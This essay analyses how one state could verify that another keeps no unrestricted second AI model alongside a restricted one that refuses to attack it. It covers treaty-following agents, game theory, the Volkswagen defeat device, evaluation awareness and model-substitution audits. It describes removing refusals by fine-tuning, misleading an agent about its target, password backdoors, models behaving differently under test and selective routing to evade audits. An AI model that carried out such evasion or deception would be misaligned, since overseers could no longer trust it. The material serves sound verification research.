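# Verifying that a state has no unrestricted second AI model

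## The problem of a second, unrestricted model

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. When the agreement concerns artificial intelligence, the thing to check may be just a large computer file, and a state can hold several versions of it. A government could build an AI model that refuses to attack another country, invite that country's experts to test the refusals, and keep a second model without those refusals for its armed forces. Researchers who study AI agreements have not yet solved the problem of how the other country could rule this out.

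Suppose state B has given up building frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and in exchange state A has promised that its own AI will never attack B's systems, such as its power grid or military networks. To back up this promise, A lets B's experts spend as long as they like trying to make a model plan a break-in at B's grid operator, and the model refuses every time.

A is the state that makes the promise, and B is the state that the promise protects. The restricted model is the one A shows, which is trained to refuse the uses A has promised to give up. A second model is any other model available to A that lacks those refusals, even if A did not build it or it is less capable than the restricted model.

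A offers B a disposition-based assurance, meaning that A's AI will itself refuse to break A's promise. A disposition is a model's stable tendency, instilled by training, to act or refuse in a certain way. The proposal for treaty-following agents in the law article *Treaty-Following AI* rests on the same idea. B depends heavily on this assurance because, unlike a state that has kept its own frontier models, it cannot answer a breach in kind. The article describes a similar vulnerability in deals where a leading state promises to share the benefits of AI. A lagging state may fear that the leader will go back on the promise once the capability gap has grown large.

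### What a model is made of

The restricted model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the trained weights and the chips to run them can use or change the model without asking anyone. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference.

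The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages by which developers make such a model. In pre-training, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Pre-training uses much of a model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make it. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to requests.

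Post-training follows, and much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples and with far less compute. Trainers can reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Models mostly learn to refuse requests at this stage. To make its restricted model, A would give the model requests for attacks on B's systems and reward it for declining, until it declined reliably.

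Developers then add safeguards around the weights. A system prompt, a hidden text that precedes every conversation, gives the model its role and rules. Filters block dangerous requests or answers, and access rules determine who may use the model and for what. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights and are copied with them, but safeguards belong to one installation, and whoever runs it can edit them.

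Weights are also easier to copy than the usual objects of arms control. A state that hands over a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less, but a state that hands over its weights can keep an identical copy, and neither file records how many others exist. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He concludes that a state could delete every copy of a model and still find it infeasible to prove this to other states. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, but his point about copies doesn't depend on that aim.

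### Four routes to a second model

A could come by a second model in four ways, and they differ enormously in what they leave for an outsider to notice.

The most laborious way to get a second model is a separate full training run, in which A repeats the whole process somewhere else and leaves out the refusals. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. Installations of that size are hard to overlook. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, describes data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, though the underlying estimates run to tens of millions if they include every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company.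 Barnett suggests that with so small a pool, a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

The trace of a full run shrinks over time, though, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. The estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Even at the threefold rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 of the same chips in two years. The preparatory research leaves a smaller trace still. According to an analysis Scher cites, around half of the algorithmic advances in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came from work that used less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

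A could instead copy the restricted model's weights and fine-tune the copy. Modest further training can remove refusals, a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses in connection with models that anyone can download. A may also be able to start from the base model, which lacks refusals because developers mostly add them after pre-training. If A kept the base model, it can fine-tune that model for its military without the refusal training. So A probably already has most of a second model, unless it destroyed the intermediate versions.

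A can change the safeguards without any training. If its promise depends on a filter or on a paragraph of the system prompt, A can delete either one on the machines its military uses. A then has, in effect, a second model, even though its weights are identical to those B tested. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to get round this way, but A's operators control every word that reaches the model, and they could describe B's grid to it as a training range that A owns. According to the International AI Safety Report, users of current systems still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A's military would be the operator, so it would not have to work against the operator's safeguards as those users do.

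Finally, A could get a model from elsewhere. Developers publish the weights of many capable models and cannot recall them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that advanced open-weight models lag the best proprietary ones by only several months; the International AI Safety Report says less than a year. A downloaded model would usually be worse than A's own frontier models, but it might be good enough to use against B, which has none. An ally could also give A a model's weights, or A's intelligence services could steal them. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

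The table lists the trace each route leaves. The entries for the full training run rest on the published estimates above, as do the terabyte of weights and the few chips needed to run a model. The other entries are judgements based on what the work involves.

| Route to a second model | Chips | Time | Power | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full training run | 10,000 to 100,000 | Weeks or months | A large supply, visible from outside | Frontier researchers, from a pool of thousands or tens of thousands |
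| Fine-tuned copy of the restricted model | Far fewer, possibly a corner of a cluster that A already runs | Short compared with pre-training | Hard to tell from a data centre's ordinary load | A small team |
| Same weights, changed safeguards or instructions | None beyond those already running the model | As long as the edit takes | No change | A few administrators |
| Model from elsewhere | A few, to run it | As long as it takes to copy about a terabyte | Little | A few; more if A steals it |

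Whichever route A takes, it still needs chips to run the resulting model. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. Large-scale use would take many more, but chips running a fine-tuned copy do the same kind of work as chips running the restricted model, and the two may be hard to tell apart from outside the building.

### Three claims and two words

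B wants to know that A's AI will not attack it. That assurance depends on several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

B's experts can directly test the claim "this model refuses", because it concerns only the file in front of them. Their tests may still mislead them, because models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, according to the International AI Safety Report.

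The claim "This is the model in use" covers the places where A has told B that its AI is at work. It is true if those places run the weights B tested, with the safeguards B saw, and continue to do so. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the same problem for system prompts. Treaty parties could publish their prompts, but they would then need a way to verify that each other's agents run with the published text and continue to do so.

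The claim "No other model is in use" covers everywhere else, including A's other ministries, its military sites and any computers it rents abroad. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that a state could make such a claim false simply by routing the forbidden task through agents that another government department runs. The claim is hard to check because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes about inference, a monitor has to cover every running instance, and one that it misses may be the one that breaks the agreement.

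Suppose B's experts find no flaw in the restricted model, and A then runs exactly that model in its tax office and foreign ministry while B watches. A has shown that the model refuses prohibited requests and that it is in use. But if a cyber unit on a closed base is running a copy fine-tuned to remove the restrictions, A's promise is worthless, even though everything it showed B is genuine. B's tests would have had the same results without the copy, so B can learn little from them about whether one exists.

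Hardly any state could truthfully claim to have "no other model" in the strict sense, either. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train its refusals away, so A, like any university, has a second model available to it. A workable promise would have to be narrower. It might forbid only the use of unrestricted models, but then A could keep a copy on a drive until it decided to load it. Or it might cover only models above some level of capability, but then somebody would have to set that level, and A might be able to hurt a country like B with a model well short of the frontier.

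*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem in much the same way. A verifier has to establish that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means both accounting for what the known data centres do and ruling out hidden ones. The paper deals with uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. That scope clearly covers a separate training run and might cover a second model that A deployed on a mass scale, but it would not cover a fine-tuned copy that A keeps for a handful of operations.

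Nuclear inspectors have separate words for the two halves of this task. Under treaties called comprehensive safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states tell it about their nuclear material. ("Safeguards" here means the inspection system, not filters around a model.) A report by the IAEA (2013) explains that the agency may, and indeed must, check each state's declarations for two things, correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what the state has declared is true, and complete if the state has declared everything that it should have.

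Suppose A declares three data centres, one training run and one model. The declaration is correct if B finds the three centres where A said they were, the run was as large as A stated, and the model refuses as promised. It is complete only if there is no fourth centre, no undeclared job on the chips in the declared three, and no other model running on an undeclared rack. Whether the declared model refuses and whether it is in use are questions of correctness, but whether any other model is in use is a question of completeness.

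The IAEA has taken the view that nobody can deal effectively with the completeness problem in any circumstances without a high level of cooperation from the inspected state. This creates difficulties for an honest A as well as a cheating one. Barnett points out that a state may keep scrupulous track of its own AI chips and still have to convince its rivals that it has done so, and that some of the chips may be in military sites it is unwilling to open. Even if A has no second model, it may have such sites and keep them closed for reasons unrelated to B.

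## Treaty-following AI: a promise built into a model's behaviour

*Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 Institute for Law & AI working paper by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, gives the fullest account of the kind of promise that A makes to B. The paper is about AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and carry out the task themselves, planning the steps and using tools such as web search. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to use such agents for espionage, cyber operations and economic planning. A treaty could then bind a state partly through the design of its agents, which would follow the state's instructions unless doing so would breach one named treaty.

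They call the document an AI-guiding treaty. It could look like any other treaty, but it could also be far longer and more specific, because agents can search very long texts while they work. They mention obligations for individual military bases or submarine cables, so a treaty between A and B could list every substation on B's grid.

Treaty-following AI extends an earlier proposal for domestic law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They think the case for such agents is strongest when governments control them. Lawsuits and prosecutions restrain officials only weakly because of immunity rules and possible pardons, and an agent that simply follows orders does not face prison or disgrace.

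Cullen O'Keefe had already applied the idea to agreements between rivals. Two leading AI companies might want to share their future profits so that neither has to rush, but each would worry that the other's agents would put the money out of reach, for example by mailing it to shareholders. He proposed that both companies use only law-following agents, tell those agents to treat the deal as binding, and let a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, examine the agents and their development. The commitment covered every advanced agent that a company trained, used or benefited from. In principle this rules out an unrestricted second model, but the inspector would examine only the agents that the company presented.

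### Less inspection and no henchmen

Monitoring thorough enough to catch a breach tends to expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi note that this has undercut arms control agreements in the past. To be sure that nobody in A's government ever ordered an attack on B's grid, B would have to read A's orders. If A's agents refuse such orders, B only has to check the agents. B would still need inspectors, but a model is a smaller thing to inspect than a government. This makes inspection easier only if the agents that B inspects do all the work that B is worried about.

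The proposal is also meant to eliminate what Maas and Olasunkanmi call "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their state and indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break into B's grid without being told to, because it calculates that this would help A. B would see the intrusion but could not tell whether A had ordered it, and would probably assume that it had. This also hurts an honest A, which cannot prove that its agents will obey the law.

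If A is dishonest, however, it could use AI henchmen to cheat and then deny it. Many officials would balk at breaking a treaty, or would worry about foreign sanctions or what the next government might do to them. An AI agent has none of these reasons to hesitate, is less likely to go to the press, and may be better at hiding what it did. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people who delegated a task found ways to induce cheating without explicitly asking for it, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

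### The decision loop on an order to attack B

Many current agents run on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch a loop that uses these steps to check goals and plans against the treaty. They call the design straightforward but don't claim it is the most robust.

Imagine that the treaty forbids A's agents to "interfere with the operation" of B's electricity supply. An officer in A's cyber command tells an agent to get into the network of B's grid operator and leave behind a dormant program that could cut the power later. The agent would proceed as follows:

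1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in its own plan. An order to black out B's capital would fail at once. This order causes no outage, so the agent has to read further.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and works out what the words could mean. "Interfere" might cover only an actual outage, or it might also cover planting the means to cause one. The usual rules of treaty interpretation tell the agent to read the words in the light of the treaty's purpose. If the preamble says that B should be able to rely on its grid, the wider reading fits better.
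3. If the text still leaves doubt, the agent consults other sources, such as related international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to count as a breach and compares the result with the legal risk that the treaty accepts. Say the agent arrives at 80% and the treaty tolerates 5%.
5. It refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative, such as checking A's own grid for similar weaknesses. With an estimate below 5%, it would have gone ahead.

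Running all five steps before every action would take a lot of computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore suggest that agents could use rules of thumb in ordinary cases and save the full analysis for doubtful ones, much as people seldom consult a lawyer before acting.

The loop works on whatever facts the agent has, so presenting B's grid to the agent as A's own training range would defeat it. The agent's reading of the treaty may also favour A. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and Maas and Olasunkanmi fear that an agent could assume possible but very unlikely facts that favour its state. They also doubt that states would want neutral agents. A foreign ministry's lawyers look for a defensible reading that suits their employer, and A might well want the same from its agents, which in step 2 would mean choosing the narrow sense of "interfere". A tribunal that both states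 accept could limit this bias.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer either. Maas and Olasunkanmi report experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. The models described the correct method for identifying such rules, but when the scholars pressed them on how they had reached their answers, the models turned out to have run a general literature search and drawn on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, identifies as a technical gap the assumption that an agent can "reflect" on a legal question and then decide to refuse.

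Evidence on how well agents follow the law is mixed. Researchers entered AI-written memorials, without disclosing their origin, in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in which students argue an invented international case. The memorials earned average to superior marks, some of them near-perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) is closer to what B needs, because it tests whether agents break EU law while carrying out harmless everyday requests. It concludes that current training methods fall short of the legal reliability that trustworthy agents need. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), simply instructing an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes improves its compliance, but this would do little to reassure B, because A can delete the instruction.

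Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too brittle for their scheme and intend it for more capable successors. They add that B might not need to understand an agent's reasoning if both states can stress-test the agent until they are satisfied with its decisions. B could do a good deal of this testing, which would help it check the claim that the model refuses, but the tests would not show what the officer does after the refusal.

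### What the proposal concedes

The officer could take the order to another department. Whether that breaches the treaty depends on which agents the treaty covers. Maas and Olasunkanmi set out three options: only agents a state uses in certain fields, all the state's agents, or every agent operating from its territory. They adopt the first option for their analysis, under which an agent in, say, the transport ministry might lawfully do what the cyber command's agent refused to do.

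A treaty that covered all government agents would make that a breach, but A could still turn to a company. Companies cannot sign treaties, so states would have to require them by law to use treaty-following models. A treaty could also hold each state responsible for any agent operating from its territory, or require it to deploy treaty-following agents to police private ones. These rules would leave A without an excuse if B found a second model, but they would not help B find one.

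In Part VI.A, Maas and Olasunkanmi write that treaty-following agents settle whether officials could order a breach, but raise the new problem of how each state can know that the other's agents follow the treaty and will continue to do so. They say a state could get around the scheme by using hidden data centres or deniable agents that private parties nominally run.

They are fairly hopeful about detecting data centres, at least large ones. A state could rent capacity abroad, convert a Bitcoin mine or build underground, but they think many states would struggle to keep such a site secret from rivals who can monitor electricity grids and use spies. This is less reassuring for B if the second model is a fine-tuned copy that needs only a few machines.

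The table matches the paper's suggested remedies to the three claims that B cares about. The matching and the last column are judgements that go beyond the paper.

| Remedy | Claim it supports | What A could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests and checks on the training data | "This model refuses" | Use another model |
| Comparing the weights in a data centre with the approved weights, possibly with hardware that attests to them | "This is the model in use" | Run other weights elsewhere |
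| Measuring power use, to catch computation that the written reasoning does not account for | "This is the model in use" | Hide a small job in normal variation |
| Requiring agents to connect to a certified server that audits samples of their legal judgements | "This model refuses" and "This is the model in use" | Never connect the second model |
| Locking certified models against changes | "This is the model in use", over time | Develop a successor separately |
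| Searching for hidden data centres | "No other model is in use", for large sites | Use a few machines |
| Tracing attacks back to a state | "No other model is in use", after the fact | Act through a company, or leave few traces |

Most of these remedies check the agents that A has declared. Only tracing could expose a small second model, and only after an attack on B. Maas and Olasunkanmi admit that even then, an attack on protected infrastructure might not prove that AI agents were involved, let alone whose they were. If A had instead promised B a regular share of its AI profits, B would soon notice a missing payment.

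### When programs can read each other

Game theorists have studied an exact version of this problem, in which each side can inspect the other's decision-making before acting. It builds on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the version below, A and B each decide whether to hold back or attack. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

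| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by attacking whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both attack and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by both holding back. A promise to hold back does not change these payoffs.

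In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that players send computer programs to play for them, each able to read the other's source code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the simplest program that solves the dilemma. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise betrays. If A and B both send this program, both hold back and get 3. If A sends anything else, B's program attacks, and A gets 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It doesn't require A and B to trust each other or ever meet again.

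This works because the rules of the game guarantee that the program each player shows is the one that plays. Without that guarantee, A could show B the matching program but play one that always attacks. B's program would check the code it was shown and hold back, so A would get 5 and B nothing. A state's restricted model corresponds to the program A shows, and an unrestricted second model to the program A plays.

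B is also in a weaker position than a player in the game. In the game, the threat of betrayal keeps A honest, but under the treaty B cannot betray A in return. B could leave the treaty or restart its own AI programme, but by then the damage might be done.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that program equilibrium assumes each side has complete knowledge of the other's code, but AI systems built with today's methods may remain as opaque as human brains. She also points out that even a fully transparent agent might have secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection. State A, for example, could set up a second model the week before it admitted inspectors.

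Admitting inspectors can also harm an honest state. DiGiovanni and Clifton model a country that could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The same visit would reveal a weak point that the rival could attack by surprise, so the country keeps the inspectors out, and war can follow even though a settlement would have left both countries better off. In their model, the country can avoid this outcome by using a device that discloses its secrets only if the rival has committed itself not to exploit them. The device also needs a guarantee that the rival will act as it has shown it will.

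### Paper assurances

States have given up weapons, or the right to build them, in return for assurances much weaker than an AI model they could test. In December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest with Ukraine, which had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. The memorandum provided for consultations if questions arose, but not for inspections or penalties. Ukraine had sent the last of the warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

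In April 1995 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members. China's promise was unconditional, but the other four made an exception for a country that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state. The recipients could not check these promises, which covered only how the weapons would be used and left the missiles in place.

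A might want a similar exception. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments by AI systems can leave no way out when the stakes are high. If B attacked first, A's agents would still refuse to hit back unless the treaty allowed it. Without such an exception, even a government that means to keep its word might hold a second model in reserve.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why written promises lose force as a state grows stronger. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A public promise works because breaking it would harm the state, for example by damaging its reputation. But harm that looks serious today may look trivial beside the gains from overwhelming superiority, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the upper hand. Even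 a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once domination is within reach.

Patell and Guest distinguish such promises from "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make the harmful act extremely difficult or impossible. A model that refuses to attack B would be such a guarantee if A had nothing else to use. If A has a second model, it can still attack, and the refusals add little to a written promise. Even a small addition may be useful, because Patell and Guest argue that a worried state does not always need certainty, and that a modest rise in its confidence might keep it from starting a preventive war. B's confidence should rise a little when A lets it test a model, but no further than the tests justify.

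### What the restricted model still does

Even if A had an unrestricted second model on a closed base, running the restricted model everywhere else in its government would make B safer from accidents and from people acting without orders, which are dangers even when A's government means no harm. The agents in A's ministries would be much less likely to break into B's grid on their own initiative for A's benefit. The restricted model's refusals could also stop an officer who wanted to attack B without his government's approval, provided he had no access to the base. They might also help against outsiders who hijack A's agents by planting hidden instructions in the files or web pages the agents read.

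If A's government wanted to attack B, somebody would have to deliberately keep or make a second model, find machines for it, give people access and order them to attack. If that came to light, A could hardly blame a runaway agent, and B would know that A had acted deliberately.

The staff who set up a second model might also reveal it, since they may have the scruples and fears that Maas and Olasunkanmi find missing in agents. This protection is weaker when fewer people are needed to set up the model, and once it is running, the agents themselves are unlikely to tell anyone.

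## Volkswagen's emissions tests and the limits of testing one model

B's experts are in a similar position to a regulator who has to approve a car after a laboratory test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal emissions limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. Regulators did not learn why until 2015.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

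In the official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. The limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutant at issue, was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

The study that caught Volkswagen was meant to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible, not to look for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to use diesel cars sold in the US as evidence, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The three cars in the study were a BMW X5, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat (West Virginia Public Broadcasting, *WVU researchers help bust Volkswagen for pollution violations*).

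For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on Californian highways, in city traffic and up and down a mountain road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, depending on the route, and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed around or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens.

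On the rollers, both Volkswagens passed easily, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre. The team had already checked the cars for fault codes. It also ran its portable instruments alongside the laboratory's during the official test of one Volkswagen, and the NOx readings differed by less than a fifth, so faulty instruments could not explain the road results. On US06, a more aggressive laboratory schedule, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by about 58% while the other came in 97% below it, so that schedule would have caught only one of the cars.

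Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested technical causes, such as a catalyst that was too small, and limited their conclusions to the three cars. Their report appeared in May 2014. Sixteen months later, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's air regulator that the cars had a second set of engine settings, or calibration, intended to run only during certification tests. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, they did so after that regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had demanded an explanation.

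EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, an article by a campaign group, mentions a recall of 11 million worldwide. The EPA had already accused Volkswagen of installing such a "defeat device" in 1973, but it did not announce that it would screen for them until September 2015, a week after it made its new accusation public.

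The road tests worked because the team could drive the same cars as customers, in the same places, and the software did not classify those drives as tests. Regulators could then demand an explanation for the gap between road and laboratory emissions.

Volkswagen's software is like a restricted model that refuses only while B tests it. B also relies on the claims that the restricted model is in use and that no other model is. Either claim can be false even if the restricted model behaves the same whether or not B is testing it.

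### A model that behaves differently under test

A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, partly because test questions tend to read differently from ordinary users' requests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model made by the US company Anthropic, recognised tests of whether it behaved as intended and often identified their precise purpose.

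Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave them a direction. They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction towards "real user".

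They tried this score on 100 real conversations and 100 questions from a benchmark that measures honesty. An uninformative score would rank a random real conversation above a random test question half the time. In each of the six models, at the layer where the method worked best, this score did so more than 70% of the time.

The models rarely wrote that they might be in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to honesty questions from each model and had another model look for signs of awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score was also a poor predictor of which prompts would draw such a remark, with a correlation always below 0.19. B's experts therefore could not rule out evaluation awareness just because the restricted model's written reasoning didn't mention a test.

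These results don't show that the models behaved worse when they took a prompt for real. None of the six is a frontier model, and the score may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions. Still, Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

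A could also deliberately do what Volkswagen did, by training the restricted model to refuse any request to attack B unless it contained a password. Developers already train similar backdoors into their models to prove ownership (Bruckner 2026, *One Token Is Enough*). B's experts could test the model for months without typing the password.

Better tests would reduce this risk. B could write test requests that look like the real traffic from A's ministries and mix them with it. If A gave B access to the activations, B could use a score like the one above to find and rewrite the prompts that stand out as tests. A hidden password is harder to deal with, and B would probably need to study the weights and the training records as well as the model's answers. But in each case the evidence is in the model that A has handed over, or in the record of how A made it.

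### A different model behind the interface

Many companies sell access to models through an interface that takes text from a customer and sends text back. The customer asks for a model by name but cannot directly see which model answered, so a reseller can save money by passing the request to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the auditor's task as deciding whether the provider's answers follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's. The auditor must make few errors in either direction, even if the provider takes countermeasures. B would face the same task wherever A claimed to be running the restricted model.

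Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Because Meta had published the weights, they could generate reference answers themselves. In the main version of their test, they sent the same 25 prompts to a provider and to the reference model and collected ten answers per prompt from each, or 250 from each side. They then measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. Their statistic is

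D = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two provider answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and a provider answer)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and two provider answers match at 12, but a reference answer and a provider answer match at only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The auditor compares this value with those D takes by chance when all the answers come from the reference model, and raises an alarm if D is unusually large.

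In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, where an endpoint is one company's version of one model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. A mismatch does not prove that the company swapped the model, because it may, for example, have stored the weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the answers slightly.

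In one laboratory test, they fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples and checked whether the method could tell it from the original. It could more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples, and even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If A trained away the refusals in a copy of the restricted model, B might therefore be able to detect the change from the copy's answers to harmless questions, provided B could query it.

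Other audits from 2026 use different signals. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers that offer access to models in countries where the makers do not sell them. They sent each endpoint a set of questions designed to tell models apart and compared the answers with a database of known models. Bruckner asked models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours different answers, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint.

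Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked about obscure facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, where it often repeats the same wrong answer. In one experiment, four reference models repeated their earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. The table gives the size and results of each audit.

| Audit | Sample of live services | Did not match | Errors on known cases |
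|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 endpoints at nine companies | 11 | Caught a median of 77% of simulated changes, with the false-alarm rate set at 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 | Missed 5% of substitutes, wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints |
| Bruckner, 2026 | 34 pairs of providers offering the same model | 10 pairs | 7.3% of each kind of error |
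| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 endpoints on six platforms | 7 | Caught all 155 substitutions, no false alarms in 16 honest cases |

The samples do not represent the market, and the last column comes from different experiments, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Still, the audits show that an outsider with a small budget can often detect a substituted model. Bruckner's survey of 165 models took about 326,000 requests and cost under $35. Fang and colleagues put the cost of auditing an endpoint that claims to serve OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67.

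A substitute model can still score nearly as well as the real one on some tests. At one reseller, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini gave answers that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues ran both models on standard tests, the small model scored 42.9% on very hard science questions and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, but on competition mathematics the scores were 3.3% and 14.4%. They warn that an endpoint that passes in one period may serve a different model in the next, so B would have to repeat its audits for as long as the promise lasted.

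An honest A might also fail such an audit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that, in a test of 16 models, even minor configuration changes led to rejection for some of them. A tax office that ran the restricted model with its own system prompt could cause a false alarm. B could avoid some false alarms by running its reference copy with the same prompt, if A disclosed it.

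A provider can also send only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' method detected the substitute 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to it, but the provider chose those requests at random. The estimates may fail if the provider chooses requests by their content or recognises an audit. A state with a second model would have a strong reason to route selectively, and it could do so by user account, giving its officers the second model and everyone else the restricted one.

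### A model that nobody tests

The resellers in these audits gave their substitutes to paying customers, so anyone who bought access could test them. A would keep its second model away from everyone but its few intended users. If Volkswagen had built a separate fleet of dirty cars and driven them only on a private track, the team from West Virginia could have tested every car on sale without finding anything wrong.

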